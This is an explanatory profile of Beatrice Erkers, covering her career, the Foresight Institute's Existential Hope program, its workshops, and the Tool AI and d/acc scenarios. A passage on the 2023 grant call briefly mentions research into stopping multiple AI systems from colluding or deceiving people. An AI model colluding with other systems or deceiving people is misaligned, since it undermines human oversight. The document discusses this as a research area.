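# Beatrice Erkers: career and work at the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program

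## How did Beatrice Erkers go from literature and publishing to the Foresight Institute?

Beatrice Erkers directs the Existential Hope program at the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. She leads the program's efforts to imagine futures that people would want to build with those technologies and co-hosts its podcast, according to the institute's *Beatrice Erkers* staff page.

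Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986, according to the Foresight Institute's *About* page. Other accounts add a third founder, James C. Bennett, who now sits on the board. Drexler was a pioneer of nanotechnology, which aims to build things at the scale of atoms and molecules, and the institute began as a place to advance that work. Its fields now also include AI, neurotechnology, space, and biotechnology for longer lives. Foresight describes itself as a research organization, but it mostly offers support for other people's research through grants, prizes, fellowships, and events. Its team is small, with twelve people listed in November 2026, including an advisor and a part-time finance chief.

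Erkers came to Foresight through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, including with their donations and careers. Since 2011, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of hours in an average career, has worked on the question of how to do the most good with a career. Its website offers a career guide, a podcast, a job board and articles on the problems its staff consider most pressing.

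Foresight already had ties to the effective altruism movement. Peterson gave 80,000 Hours an interview about computer security and the risks of advanced technology, and Foresight announced a talk by her on "High-Leverage Altruism" at the movement's fourth annual conference. These ties make it less surprising that a nonprofit with roots in nanotechnology would look for staff among effective altruists.

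### Existential hope and the eucatastrophe

The phrase "existential hope" comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015) that is mainly about how to define an existential catastrophe. Defining it simply as human extinction seems wrong. If a totalitarian regime took over the earth, made escape impossible, and ruled for thousands of years until a supervolcano killed everyone, that definition would count the volcano as the catastrophe, even though the regime had ruined things long before.

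Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so his definition covers this case. It is less clear whether it covers a regime that leaves people a slight chance of getting out. If that regime's arrival counts as an existential catastrophe, it is hard to know what to say when people do get out and the loss turns out not to have been permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the kind of event that anyone worried about existential risk would want to prevent.

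Cotton-Barratt and Ord dealt with this by using expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 units and life under the regime is worth nothing. If the regime takes over and leaves a one-in-ten chance of escape, expected value falls from 100 to 10, which is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the last chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 10 to 0, which is another existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 10 back to 100.

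They call a jump like that an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J.R.R. Tolkien had coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale, from the Greek *eu-*, "good", and "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. English has no ordinary word for the chance of a good thing, so "hope" in the report means a probability rather than a mood.

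Their example is the origin of life. They add multicellular life and intelligence, but only to the extent that these were not inevitable. If something was nearly certain to happen, the expected value beforehand already included it, so its happening adds almost nothing.

Bostrom's definition already measures humanity against the best it could achieve, so missing a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, and the new term may not be needed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede the overlap but reply that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life never starts on a planet where it might have, it is much clearer to say that a eucatastrophe didn't happen than that a catastrophe went on for billions of years. They also thought that the two terms fit two kinds of existing work, since some people were trying to avert specific threats and others to make the world robust to whatever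 came. Hilary Greaves later devoted a section of *Concepts of existential catastrophe* to the inverse notion, events as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and discussed how useful it would be in practice.

Erkers uses the vocabulary more loosely. Bill Burke interviewed her for the 4 March 2026 episode of *Blue Sky*, his weekly podcast about optimism. According to the episode summary, *Beatrice Erkers Describes Her Work at the Foresight Institute*, she explained eucatastrophes as events that increase the value in the world and gave penicillin as her example. Penicillin certainly did that, but it is much less clear whether it was an *existential* eucatastrophe. It would have to have made the whole long-run future worth far more in expectation, and saving a great many lives doesn't show that it did. The example suits a general audience because everybody has heard of penicillin and can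 see that it was good without a probability estimate.

Erkers also uses "hope" to mean an attitude a person can adopt, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord's existential hope doesn't depend on how anyone feels. She described hope to Burke as "optimism with a plan", meaning that one takes the obstacles seriously and still believes a better outcome is possible.

### Uppsala and the publishing house

Erkers has given two public accounts of how she got to Foresight, and they don't quite match. One is the Burke interview. The other, written much closer to the events, is *Writing about my job*, which she posted on 18 October 2021 to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, under the username elteerkers (now elte). She wrote it for people in the movement whose careers had been messier than they would have liked, and she firmly counted herself among them.

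Erkers was the first person in her family to go to university, and she says she chose what to study by asking what would be the most fun. She studied fashion design for a year, came to find it too whimsical, and switched to comparative literature because she thought she would probably be good at reading. She then took a master's degree in history of science and ideas, which studies how scientific and other ideas developed in the societies around them. Both degrees are from Uppsala University, according to another version of the Foresight Institute staff page. Her author biography at Big Think, an online magazine, has the same sentence about her degrees word for word, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. She has also taken courses in AI alignment and political communication, and volunteered for Effective Altruism Uppsala, the movement's local group. No public source gives her thesis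 subject, the name of the publisher she later worked for, or the date she started at Foresight.

In a 2021 post, Erkers said she did not recommend her degrees to anyone. She thought literature and history were great to read and study, but if she could choose again she would take something like law, which would have taught her a lot and shown employers that she was serious and competent. She wrote that in Sweden, admitting to a literature or history degree was much like admitting to being a slacker. Her complaint was about how employers see these degrees, and it leaves open what she got out of the subjects. Training in the history of science looks like decent preparation for a job that consists of asking what new technology might do to a society, though she didn't argue this in the post.

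After graduating she struggled to find work, then got a job as editorial coordinator and web editor at a non-fiction publishing house, where she stayed for two years. She alternated between loving and hating it. She met interesting people and travelled to interesting places, but the house was very hierarchical and the role didn't stretch her. She also had no full-time position, poor pay and no social security, which she considered typical of cultural work. Not being listened to much seems to have done the most damage. She lost confidence in her own judgement and found it hard to believe that someone in her state could contribute anything to effective altruism.

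She did credit the job with teaching her routine administration, dull work that an organization depends on but that often goes unnoticed. She expected this to make her a better manager of whoever did that work next. She had also learned that she wanted a role where her judgement mattered, with some long stretches of concentrated writing and thinking, broken up by meetings and collaboration. She added that readers could learn all this from the 80,000 Hours website instead of through experience.

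### The advert

Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the 2021 post, Erkers spent a long time applying for many jobs, holding out for ones she really wanted. She then saw an advert in a Facebook group for effective altruism jobs. Foresight was looking for a part-time social media manager, and she applied and got the job.

According to the summary of the 2026 interview, she decided against a PhD because she wanted her work to have more of a positive impact on the world. That wish and an internship led her to 80,000 Hours, where she found her position at Foresight. The summary doesn't include where or when she did the internship, and she mentioned neither the internship nor the PhD in 2021. The internship and the decision about the PhD may have come before the publishing job or during it.

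The 2021 post is better evidence than the summary of where she saw the advert. She wrote it herself, not long after the event, and named the type of group and the exact role, while the summary covers several years of her life in two sentences. The two versions may not conflict. She knew 80,000 Hours by 2021, since she recommended its website in the post, and it could easily have got her thinking about work in terms of impact and so led her to the sort of Facebook group where Foresight was advertising. The vacancy could also have appeared in both places. Still, it is probably too simple to say that she found the job through 80,000 Hours.

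After Erkers had worked part-time for a few months, Foresight wanted more help with operations. She offered to do it and got a full-time position. By October 2021 she was communications director, so she must have started at Foresight at least a few months earlier.

Her advice to others in the post follows her own route fairly closely. She considered part-time work a good way in and thought direction mattered more than speed. She advised applicants to explain why they want the particular job, so that both sides can judge the fit, and to show that they've done similar work, even unpaid, such as running social media for a nonprofit. She had organized a project in her free time to get experience that her day job couldn't give her. In her view, applicants needn't be experts in the organization's field, but they should know its ideas and care about them. The advice comes from someone for whom it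 worked, and she didn't discuss how many people do all of this and still hear nothing back, although she did warn that job-hunting is a numbers game.

### What the communications job involved

Erkers noted that she had more operations work than a communications director would have at a larger organization, where the roles are more separate. She spent much of her time on email, internal meetings to coordinate with colleagues, and external meetings for current projects. Her other tasks varied widely, from looking into a question raised at the previous day's meeting to posting on social media or proofreading a white paper. On the Tuesday when she wrote the post, her to-do list included sending emails for a marketing campaign, arranging travel for a conference and preparing for a board meeting.

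She liked working at Foresight very much. Her colleagues encouraged her to bring ideas, she took part in discussions about the institute's direction, and she could see that her daily work made a difference to it. Nearly all of these were the opposite of things she had disliked in publishing. She listed no dislikes about Foresight, but this is weak evidence that she had none, since she was writing publicly about her current employer on a site where some of her colleagues might well have seen it.

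Neither account describes her moving to California for the job. She was living in Sweden when she wrote the post, and when the institute later advertised for a Communications Specialist, the role was fully remote, with a preference for candidates in Europe, ideally in Stockholm. Her operations work kept growing, and an older Foresight Institute biography lists her as chief of operations while she was also managing the Existential Hope program.

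## How did she move from operations to leading the Existential Hope program?

Erkers made the move gradually. She ran operations and the Existential Hope program at the same time for at least about two years, and kept the program when someone else took over operations.

In October 2021 she was communications director with extra operations duties, as she explained in *Writing about my job*. By 26 August 2022 the Foresight Institute's podcast notes introduced her as chief of operations and program manager of the "Existential Hope group", and they still did on 29 June 2023. Podcast notes are weak evidence for exact dates, since Foresight could have edited them later, and these seem poorly proofread. The June 2023 notes call Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, its "president and COO", which is probably a mistake, since Foresight was a very small nonprofit and Erkers was already its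 chief of operations.

Better documents confirm that she held both jobs, but they give the second one different titles. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023), a report on a workshop that February, lists her as "COO & Existential Hope Director", while her biography just below says "program manager". Both titles probably described the same work, so the later change from manager to director may not have been a promotion.

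The last firm date for the COO title is 8 May 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published a guest post by her and Duettmann, *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (2024). The Foresight Institute's website still listed her as chief of operations in April 2025, but staff pages are often out of date. Karolina Eklöw joined as chief operating officer in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Karolina Eklöw* profile. Erkers must therefore have given up the title between May 2024 and the end of 2025, most likely in 2025. Eklöw's work includes running $5 million in grants and a fellowship program. Operations may have become too big to combine with other work, though that is a guess.

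Since then Foresight has used two titles for Erkers. It listed her on its website as "Existential Hope Director" in February 2026. It has also used "Program Director, Existential Hope", which seems to have been online by November 2025 and was still in use on 1 December 2026. Because the dates overlap, it isn't clear which title is older. They seem more likely to come from two versions of a staff page than from two different jobs.

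### Who founded what

Foresight now describes Erkers as "Co-founder and Director" of the program. But Moore (2018), writing in August 2018 for the reasoning-skills site Clearer Thinking, introduced existentialhope.com as a new website and named Duettmann as its founder. The site was then mostly a reading list, with 24 Google Docs that anyone could comment on, covering topics from existentialist philosophy and nuclear war to life extension. Duettmann wanted people to replace fatalism with "intelligent optimism", and she thought philosophy wouldn't be enough without tools that led to action. There is no evidence that Erkers was at Foresight that early, so she is unlikely to have co-founded the site.

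Most likely, Duettmann founded the website and she and Erkers later built a program around it, with a podcast, workshops and fellowships. This is an inference, but their biographies in the 2023 workshop report fit it well. In hers, Duettmann is the founder of existentialhope.com and the director of five Foresight programs, on cooperation, molecular machines, biotechnology, neurotechnology and space. Existential Hope isn't among them, and Erkers manages it, according to her own biography. The title of co-founder also implies at least one other founder, who was most likely Duettmann.

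The distinction between the website and the program isn't always clear, though. Foresight uses the same name for both, and it wrote in podcast notes from 2022 and 2023 that Existential Hope "was created to collect positive and possible scenarios for the future", which could describe either. The word "co-founder" doesn't appear in Erkers's earlier biographies, and may be a later description of something that grew without a founding date. She was working on the theme by January 2022, when she asked on the EA Forum, as elteerkers, what gave people a feeling of existential hope. The program's interview with the physicist Chiara Marletto, *On Existential Hope & Human Creativity* (2022), followed that June.

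Duettmann has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, where she focused on AI safety. She also co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, a book about technologies that help people cooperate voluntarily. She and Erkers chaired the 2023 workshop together, co-host the podcast, and jointly hosted a hackathon in 2024, according to the Foresight Institute's *2024 Xhope TAI Institution Design Hackathon* page.

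Erkers seems to do more of the work behind the scenes than Duettmann. She wrote the hackathon report and, according to her Big Think biography, oversees the podcast's platform. Duettmann gave the introduction at the hackathon and was on the 2023 speaker list, which did not include Erkers. This is roughly what one would expect, since Duettmann also runs the institute, but it is weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

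### Existential Hope Day

The 2023 workshop, Existential Hope Day, took place in San Francisco on 27 February. Erkers had announced it in January in an EA Forum post, *Existential Hope Day, satellite to EAG Bay Area, February 27*, as a side event to Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference series. She complained that people paid a lot of attention to threats to human existence and little to what they should aim for instead. The event was meant to map both the risks and the possibilities.

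Toby Ord, who had co-written the paper that introduced existential hope, gave a fireside chat. The other speakers included the economist Robin Hanson, the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen, and Gaia Dempsey of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Tushant Jha, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what economies are trying to maximize in the long run. Possible answers include well-being, the satisfaction of people's preferences, and what people are able to do and be. The question is awkward for anyone describing a good future, because people who agree on a picture of abundance can still disagree about its purpose.

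Participants then wrote six scenarios of their own. In "Good Singularity", technology advances at the best possible rate and stays aligned with human values. Everyone has a basic income, wildlife is safe, and a "true truth system" keeps institutions transparent. The group's timeline had fewer wars, higher approval ratings for Congress and "windfall trusts" within ten years, and the whole scenario in place within fifty. The trusts are presumably funds for sharing out the profits of AI.

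The schedule makes "Good Singularity" easier to check than most utopias, but most of its milestones are outcomes, such as fewer wars. The group said little about how to reach them beyond better education, government, banking and so on, and it didn't explain how a truth system would settle what is true. The scenarios show how easily a group can agree on goals without working out how to achieve them. Still, it would be unfair to read the scenarios as plans, because participants had only one day and Duettmann and Erkers presented the workshop as a way of getting clearer about positive futures.

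### A call for AI safety grants

On 17 August 2023, Erkers posted a more technical announcement that the Foresight Institute would give $1–1.2 million a year for AI safety work in areas it considered underexplored. The institute launched the program because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, might arrive sooner than expected.

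The most unusual area was whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's workings in software. Foresight thought an emulated human brain might be aligned with humans simply because it was based on one, and that AGI might be less dangerous if emulations came first. It also wanted cheaper "lo-fi" attempts, such as training a model of a laboratory mouse on video of the animal's life, without any data from its brain.

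Basing software on a human brain is less reassuring than this argument suggests, because humans don't reliably treat each other well, and a person running as software could be copied or sped up in ways that no person has ever been. But Foresight left the question open, since it also invited proposals on why the area might be a bad one to focus on.

The rest of the money was for two other areas. One was cryptography and security, where Foresight wanted, among other things, ways to check AI systems without exposing private information. The other was "multipolar" scenarios, in which many AI systems interact and none dominates. Researchers in this area might use simulations or game theory to look for ways to stop the systems from colluding or deceiving people. Applicants first sent a short application with a summary, a budget, some background and two references, and Foresight aimed to reply within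 eight weeks.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Erkers's own doing. In January she had advertised Foresight workshops on brain emulation and on cryptography for AI safety, so the institute was already interested in both. The subjects are much closer to Duettmann's programs than to Existential Hope. She most likely posted the call as part of her operations and communications work.

### The hackathon on institutions for AI

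The program held its next big workshop the following February, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, and the organizers asked for something more concrete than scenarios. In *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*, Erkers (2024) described how 61 people, including mentors and judges, spent 5 and 6 February at the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco designing institutions for transformative AI, which she defined as possible future AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

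Participants began by listing goals for transformative AI and casting three votes each for the most pressing. Global governance and cooperation came first with 40 votes, followed by ethical and safe development with 31 and human potential and agency with 26. Future visioning and scenario planning, which is roughly what the Existential Hope program does, tied for last among the six categories with 14. Many participants worked on AI governance, so the result is not very surprising, but it suggests that even a sympathetic group saw other needs as more urgent.

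Next, the participants looked for gaps in the work of existing institutions, formed teams around nine proposals and had others attack their ideas. Each team then built a small prototype, such as an app, a policy draft or a simulation, and drew up a timeline and budget for turning it into a real institution. The proposals ranged in ambition from a standard process for evaluating AI systems before launch to software for managing the Earth.

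Six judges scored the proposals from 1 to 100 on expected impact, feasibility and prototype quality. Three came from the two host organizations, and the others included Tom Kalil of Schmidt Futures and Kipply Chen of the AI company Anthropic. The Flourishing Foundation won and received $10,000 for a plan to create well-being measures and certificates for AI products, meant to give companies a measure of success other than how much people use the product.

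Two runners-up got $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would bring together a representative sample of the world's population to deliberate on questions such as AI. Governments, companies or international bodies could use it when making decisions. By May, the Scenario Planning Institution had become the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which planned wargames and role-play about how people would react to transformative AI.

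In their guest post that month, Duettmann and Erkers wrote that all three were "currently being incubated into real-world institutions". This claim comes from the organizers, three months after the event, and $20,000 split between three teams is little money for building institutions. The format did fix one problem with the 2023 scenarios by requiring every team to work out who would do what next and roughly what it would cost.

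### The podcast and the program today

The Existential Hope Podcast has been the program's most regular output. Its early episodes came out on Foresight's general feed, alongside talks on cryptocurrency, cryonics and the biology of aging. Each came with a transcript, a reading list and a piece of art inspired by the conversation. Many guests in 2022 and 2023 were scientists or futurists, such as the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Anders Sandberg. In a later episode, *A Vision of Existential Hope for the New Year*, Duettmann and Erkers interviewed each other on topics including whether neurotechnology could deepen people's empathy, even with animals.

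The Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* got its own feed on 5 June 2025, according to a listing for the show. The institute turned the old feed into Foresight Institute Radio, for conference talks and seminars. An interview with the physicist David Deutsch from the new feed's first week is probably a repeat of one from April 2023 under another title, since their lengths are within about a minute of each other.

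By 2026 the podcast seemed to be aimed at a wider audience. A January 2023 episode was titled "Exploring the possibilities of nanotechnology". In March 2026 the Foresight Institute released "How dating an AI could improve your real love life", with the neuroscientist David Eagleman. Other episodes that spring covered AI and animal welfare, and whether the whole world could be richer than today's Switzerland by 2100. Guests listed on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page in December 2026 included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, who talked about how ordinary citizens had dealt with a deepfake crisis.

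Erkers runs the Existential Hope program with very little dedicated staff. On the Foresight Institute's team page in May 2026, only she and Martina Pepiciello, a communications specialist, had Existential Hope in their titles. Pepiciello's job matches one the institute advertised in 2025 to expand the program's reach. The advertised contract ran only to the end of 2026, with a chance of renewal.

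The program also supports seven fellows a year, early-career scientists and entrepreneurs who work on what Foresight considers positive futures. Fin Moorhouse, who took part in the 2024 hackathon, is one of the fellows it names. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* newsletter carries podcast updates, events and grant opportunities, and had over 17,000 subscribers by May 2026. In *What if the future could actually be good?*, the program promises readers an email roughly every two months and says it wants to help a new generation of "doers" find their place. Many more people probably come across Erkers's work through the newsletter than through the two-day event on designing institutions.

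## What has she published and argued about the future of AI?

Since 2023 Erkers has argued that people who worry about powerful technologies should also work out in some detail what they want from those technologies. She first argued this about the long-term future in general, then turned to detailed AI scenarios two years later.

### A survey with 41 answers

On 11 April 2023 she posted *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit from more overlap* to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. She wanted to know whether scientists would gain from hearing more about existential risk, and whether people who study risk would gain from knowing what scientists were working on. Foresight was in a good position to ask because it had joined in EA events since about 2015 but got very little of its money from the movement, and most of its community were scientists and entrepreneurs.

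At two Effective Altruism Global conferences, Erkers talked to about 20 people who did or coordinated work on reducing existential risk, mainly from AI and biology. All of them saw a gap between the communities, and all but one thought more overlap would help. The answers were so similar that she suspected her phrasing had led people to agree with her.

Foresight also sent a survey to about 1,800 people, and 41 replied. Of those, 90% said that ideas from effective altruism and existential risk had far to go before they were part of mainstream science and technology, and 80% said both sides could benefit from more interaction. Among the dissenters, some thought the overlap was already large, while one wanted Foresight to debunk widely accepted claims about existential risk, especially those behind attempts to slow technology down.

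The percentages are a poor guide to what scientists in general think. Almost half of the respondents said they were involved with effective altruism, and 78% already knew the concepts. The survey's title, "Help Foresight improve our work on existential risks", probably put off people who didn't care about the subject. Erkers suggested that the low number of replies might mean few people in the community had heard of existential risk. This is possible, but people ignore surveys for many reasons.

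Jessica Wen, who co-directs a group that helps engineers do high-impact work, objected that there isn't really a "STEM community" to survey. Engineers, biologists and nanotechnologists have different skills and interests, and grouping them together hid which fields already had close ties with effective altruism. Only one woman had answered, so Wen called the result "more a survey of men". Erkers agreed that there was no such community and said that if she wrote the post again, she would make clear that she had asked Foresight's own circle. She was still glad she had published it because it got her this feedback.

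Another reader, who worked on building the field of AI safety, raised a problem that a better sample wouldn't fix. Many people who worry about existential risk want AI progress to slow down a lot, and this reader thought it would be very bad to play that down to get along with scientists. Erkers accepted the point. She also gave her impression of the researchers she worked with, which is probably more informative than the percentages. She wrote that they knew about the risks of their technologies but got swept up in the daily work. She wasn't sure why, and wondered whether they felt powerless or didn't consider the risks their responsibility.

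### The case for very positive futures

That October, Erkers and Vilhelm Skoglund posted a much longer essay, *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*. They asked whether people trying to shape the long-term future should give more attention to working towards and talking about "very positive futures", alongside preventing catastrophes.

The value of improving the future, compared with making survival more likely, depends a lot on how good the future would be by default if humanity survived. Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible future is worth 100 units, the default future is worth 50, and the chance of survival is 80%. Raising that chance to 90% adds 5 units of expected value, while making the default future 10 units better adds 8. But if the default future is already worth 95, the same gain in survival adds 9.5 units, and making the future the best possible adds only 4. Erkers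 and Skoglund listed the value of the default future as one of their key uncertainties. They thought few people had studied it seriously, and saw that as a reason to look into it.

They didn't treat all progress as an improvement. Drawing on Toby Ord's work, they noted that bringing progress forward looks less promising than making every later period better by some proportion, and that it does harm if it also brings extinction forward. This matters for one of their more practical arguments, that hopeful language might reach technologists who dislike talk of risk and lead them to care about safety. These technologists include "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. They recognized that the hopeful message could instead attract people who underestimate the dangers and speed up AI without enough care.

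They also argued that AI had made the subject more urgent. If AI could automate innovation, its ideas could lead to more resources, which would support more AI and so produce more ideas. A radically different world might then arrive within decades, and people would have to decide what they wanted from it sooner than they expected.

They also gave several reasons to keep the focus on existential risk instead. Reducing it may be more urgent, and may be the only practical way to affect the distant future. People tend to agree that they want to survive but disagree about what a good life afterwards would be. Utopian movements also have a bad record, in the worst cases because people who believed they were building paradise were willing to crush anyone in the way. The essay doesn't really answer this last objection, though the objection seems weaker against a project that offers several futures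 for criticism than against one that promotes a single plan.

Erkers declared a "clear bias" because she ran the Existential Hope program, and Skoglund said he was somewhat biased too because he had been closely involved with Foresight. Skoglund thought most people working on the long-term future should put their resources into existential risk. They concluded only that the hopeful approach was plausible enough to deserve some money and experiments.

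The essay also shows that Erkers knew Foresight was using "existential hope" more loosely than Cotton-Barratt and Ord had. She and Skoglund noted that the institute counted inventions such as safe fusion energy as potential eucatastrophes. Cotton-Barratt had said that even automating all the labor needed for everyone to live comfortably wouldn't qualify, because its effect on the long-term future was unclear.

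### A course for newcomers

In a comment under the essay, Erkers said Foresight was developing a course in which groups of four or five people with complementary skills would do ambitious worldbuilding, which means describing a possible future society in consistent detail. The course that came out in April 2025, *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, was free, online and self-paced, and took about an hour and a half. Foresight made it with the Future of Life Institute, according to the podcast episode that introduced it.

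When Erkers announced the course on the EA Forum, she told readers who already knew about AI risk that it probably wouldn't teach them much new. She wanted to reach newcomers, especially people outside technical fields who still wanted a say in how AI develops. The guest lecturers included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who spoke about how the leading AI companies behave, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer, who spoke about long-range thinking. Participants describe a world in 2035 and work backwards to the steps that could lead there.

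A contest tied to the course, the AI Futures Challenge 2026, offered $10,000 in prizes, half of it for the best overall world. According to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page, the organizers wanted worlds that were imaginative and hopeful, but also coherent and close enough to the present that someone could trace a path to them. These criteria were stricter than those the 2023 workshop set for its scenarios. In several of the worlds in the course's gallery, big technology companies lose their dominance and open or decentralized systems replace them. In another, "Promptopia 2035", AI exists mainly as "Tool AI", one of the two futures Erkers has described at greatest length.

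### AI Pathways

Erkers wrote those two futures with Linda Petrini, and Foresight Institute published them in August 2025 as *AI Pathways*. Both scenarios run to 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems to assist them and limit how far those systems act on their own. In the d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, people speed up technologies that protect them and spread power.

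Petrini and Erkers chose these two scenarios because people often mentioned them but rarely described them in practical detail. Public discussion kept returning to a few other futures, usually ones in which AGI arrives soon or a small group is in control. Each scenario includes a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible, and the tensions it would create. In a notice on the forum LessWrong, Foresight called them starting points for criticism and "not predictions or endorsements".

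The authors interviewed experts and then put the written reports through several rounds of feedback. They named 13 contributors for each scenario. Those for Tool AI included the economist Anton Korinek, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Cotton-Barratt. Those for d/acc included Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and coined the term "d/acc", as well as Duettmann and Christine Peterson from Foresight. The authors said that the contributors do not necessarily agree with the result.

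They also worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from the scenarios into forecasting questions. This helps with the usual problem that nobody can tell whether the world is heading towards a given scenario. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people who wrote the best comments, so it rewarded argument more than accurate forecasting. The contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. Two of the named contributors, Anthony Aguirre and Deger Turan, are from Metaculus.

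### Tool AI and the question of agents

The idea behind the Tool AI pathway is that narrower systems under human control could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. A tool might propose a hundred drug molecules and leave a chemist to decide which to test, while an agent would pick one, order the materials, run the trial and move on to the next step. With the tool, the chemist has a chance to notice a bad suggestion before testing it.

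The pathway's main drawback is that it is slower, because someone has to read the output and decide what to do. A company that removes people from that process may well overtake one that keeps them, so the pathway can't depend on each developer's good sense. When Erkers presented it at a workshop in July 2025, the organizers' summary described a future "built on coordination to limit agentic AGI". If that coordination fails in one major country, the others will find it hard to maintain their own limits.

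Poverty doesn't disappear in the scenario either. One of its proposals is for national and regional funds to own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. A reader of the launch post on the EA Forum thought this very important, because people who can no longer earn a wage could still have income and influence as owners.

The same reader questioned how popular the pathway would be. Petrini and Erkers had reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. But the reader's own surveys on two forums had found little support for banning AI agents. On the EA Forum, the ban got one vote out of 39. The reader added that the question implied a permanent ban, and that a temporary one might get more support.

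Erkers replied that the experts had seen Tool AI as a great solution, but mostly an interim one, and might have reacted differently to a future "locked in forever". As she understood it, they liked Tool AI because people could still build AGI later, once they had got used to powerful tools and set up institutions to handle something stronger.

Both results could be right, because the experts described a future they would like, while the surveys covered one way of reaching it. Someone can want tools to come first and still think a ban unworkable. Erkers's reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the pause being temporary and on people using the time well. A developer can also often turn a good enough tool into an agent by letting it act on its own suggestions.

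The pathway looked harder to reach a year later, because limiting agents would now involve taking away products that people already use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, much as the forecast *AI 2027* had predicted. This doesn't refute the scenario, which describes what could happen if people chose it.

In a podcast episode, Foresight asked Aguirre to stress-test the Tool AI scenario, including the incentives against it and who would be liable for harm. He had contributed to the scenario, so he was not a fully independent critic.

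### d/acc and its hard case

Erkers explained d/acc most fully in *The paradox at the heart of AI progress*, an article for Big Think. AI tools for designing proteins can speed up vaccine development, but they can also help someone design a pathogen, and the benefits and dangers grow together. Buterin proposes focusing less on how fast technology advances and more on which technologies come first.

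The approach is "differential" because it favors some technologies over others, ideally so that defenses arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop. It is "defensive" because it favors protective technologies, such as vaccines that countries can make locally. "Decentralized" systems don't depend on one operator who can fail or abuse the position. "Democratic" refers to how people make the rules, and Erkers's example is Linux, a free operating system whose developers debate changes in public.

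The scenario applies this to everyday infrastructure. Neighborhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money from the main grid and can disconnect during a blackout. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The authors also expected richer communities to afford better backup systems than poorer ones, which is a serious drawback in a future built around resilience.

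The reader who had questioned the Tool AI pathway objected that batteries able to store several days' power cost far too much, and that container farms would be very inefficient if they relied on artificial light. But the reader agreed that successful local energy projects would sell services to the grid rather than try to leave it. These objections are useful, and they were possible only because the scenario was specific.

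In the article, Erkers acknowledged problems with the idea itself. Almost anyone can call what they do defense, including governments that spy on their citizens. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research and one of the scenario's named contributors, told Big Think that the "defensive" framing "doesn't really cohere for me". Decentralized systems also make it less clear who has to fix things when they break.

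She said AI presents a tradeoff for d/acc. If many groups have powerful AI, they may race each other and neglect safety, but if only a few have it, they may gain lasting control over everyone else. Buterin would start by making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, using chips that need weekly permission from several international bodies. Even with permission split between several bodies, this is a surprisingly centralized measure for a philosophy that favors decentralization.

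Trust is a problem for both pathways. Erkers argued that older ways of managing dangerous technology assumed a trustworthy authority, and that this won't work now that only 17% of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. She presented this as a reason to prefer d/acc. But the Tool AI pathway seems to need trusted institutions even more than the approaches she criticized, because liability law needs courts that people respect and an agreement to limit AI agents needs somebody to enforce it.

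The d/acc and Tool AI pathways overlap. Buterin wants AI to leave more room for human control, and he thinks liability would push companies towards tools rather than autonomous agents. If he is right, a d/acc policy could bring about some of the Tool AI future without a ban.

### Talks, interviews and hope

On 14 July 2025, Erkers gave a five-minute talk on the two scenarios at a workshop on how civilization might settle down after AGI. David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, helped organize the workshop. He said in the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI".

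This verdict is discouraging from someone who had just heard the talk, but it doesn't quite apply to her scenarios. She was describing the near term, and the Tool AI pathway tries to delay AGI. The pathway doesn't explain how people would fare once AGI arrived, which is what Duvenaud was asking for. He also wished the speakers had offered more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The Metaculus questions were a step in that direction.

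The Future of Life Institute interviewed her for its podcast that September, in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The episode covered tradeoffs between safety and speed, whether people could combine the two pathways, and what different groups could do to bring them about. The institute was a friendly venue, since it had partnered with Foresight on the worldbuilding course and two of its staff had contributed to the scenarios. It also lists AI Pathways as a sub-project of its own work on positive futures. BBC Future, The SF Standard and The Beautiful Truth have also featured her work, according to Foresight's staff page.

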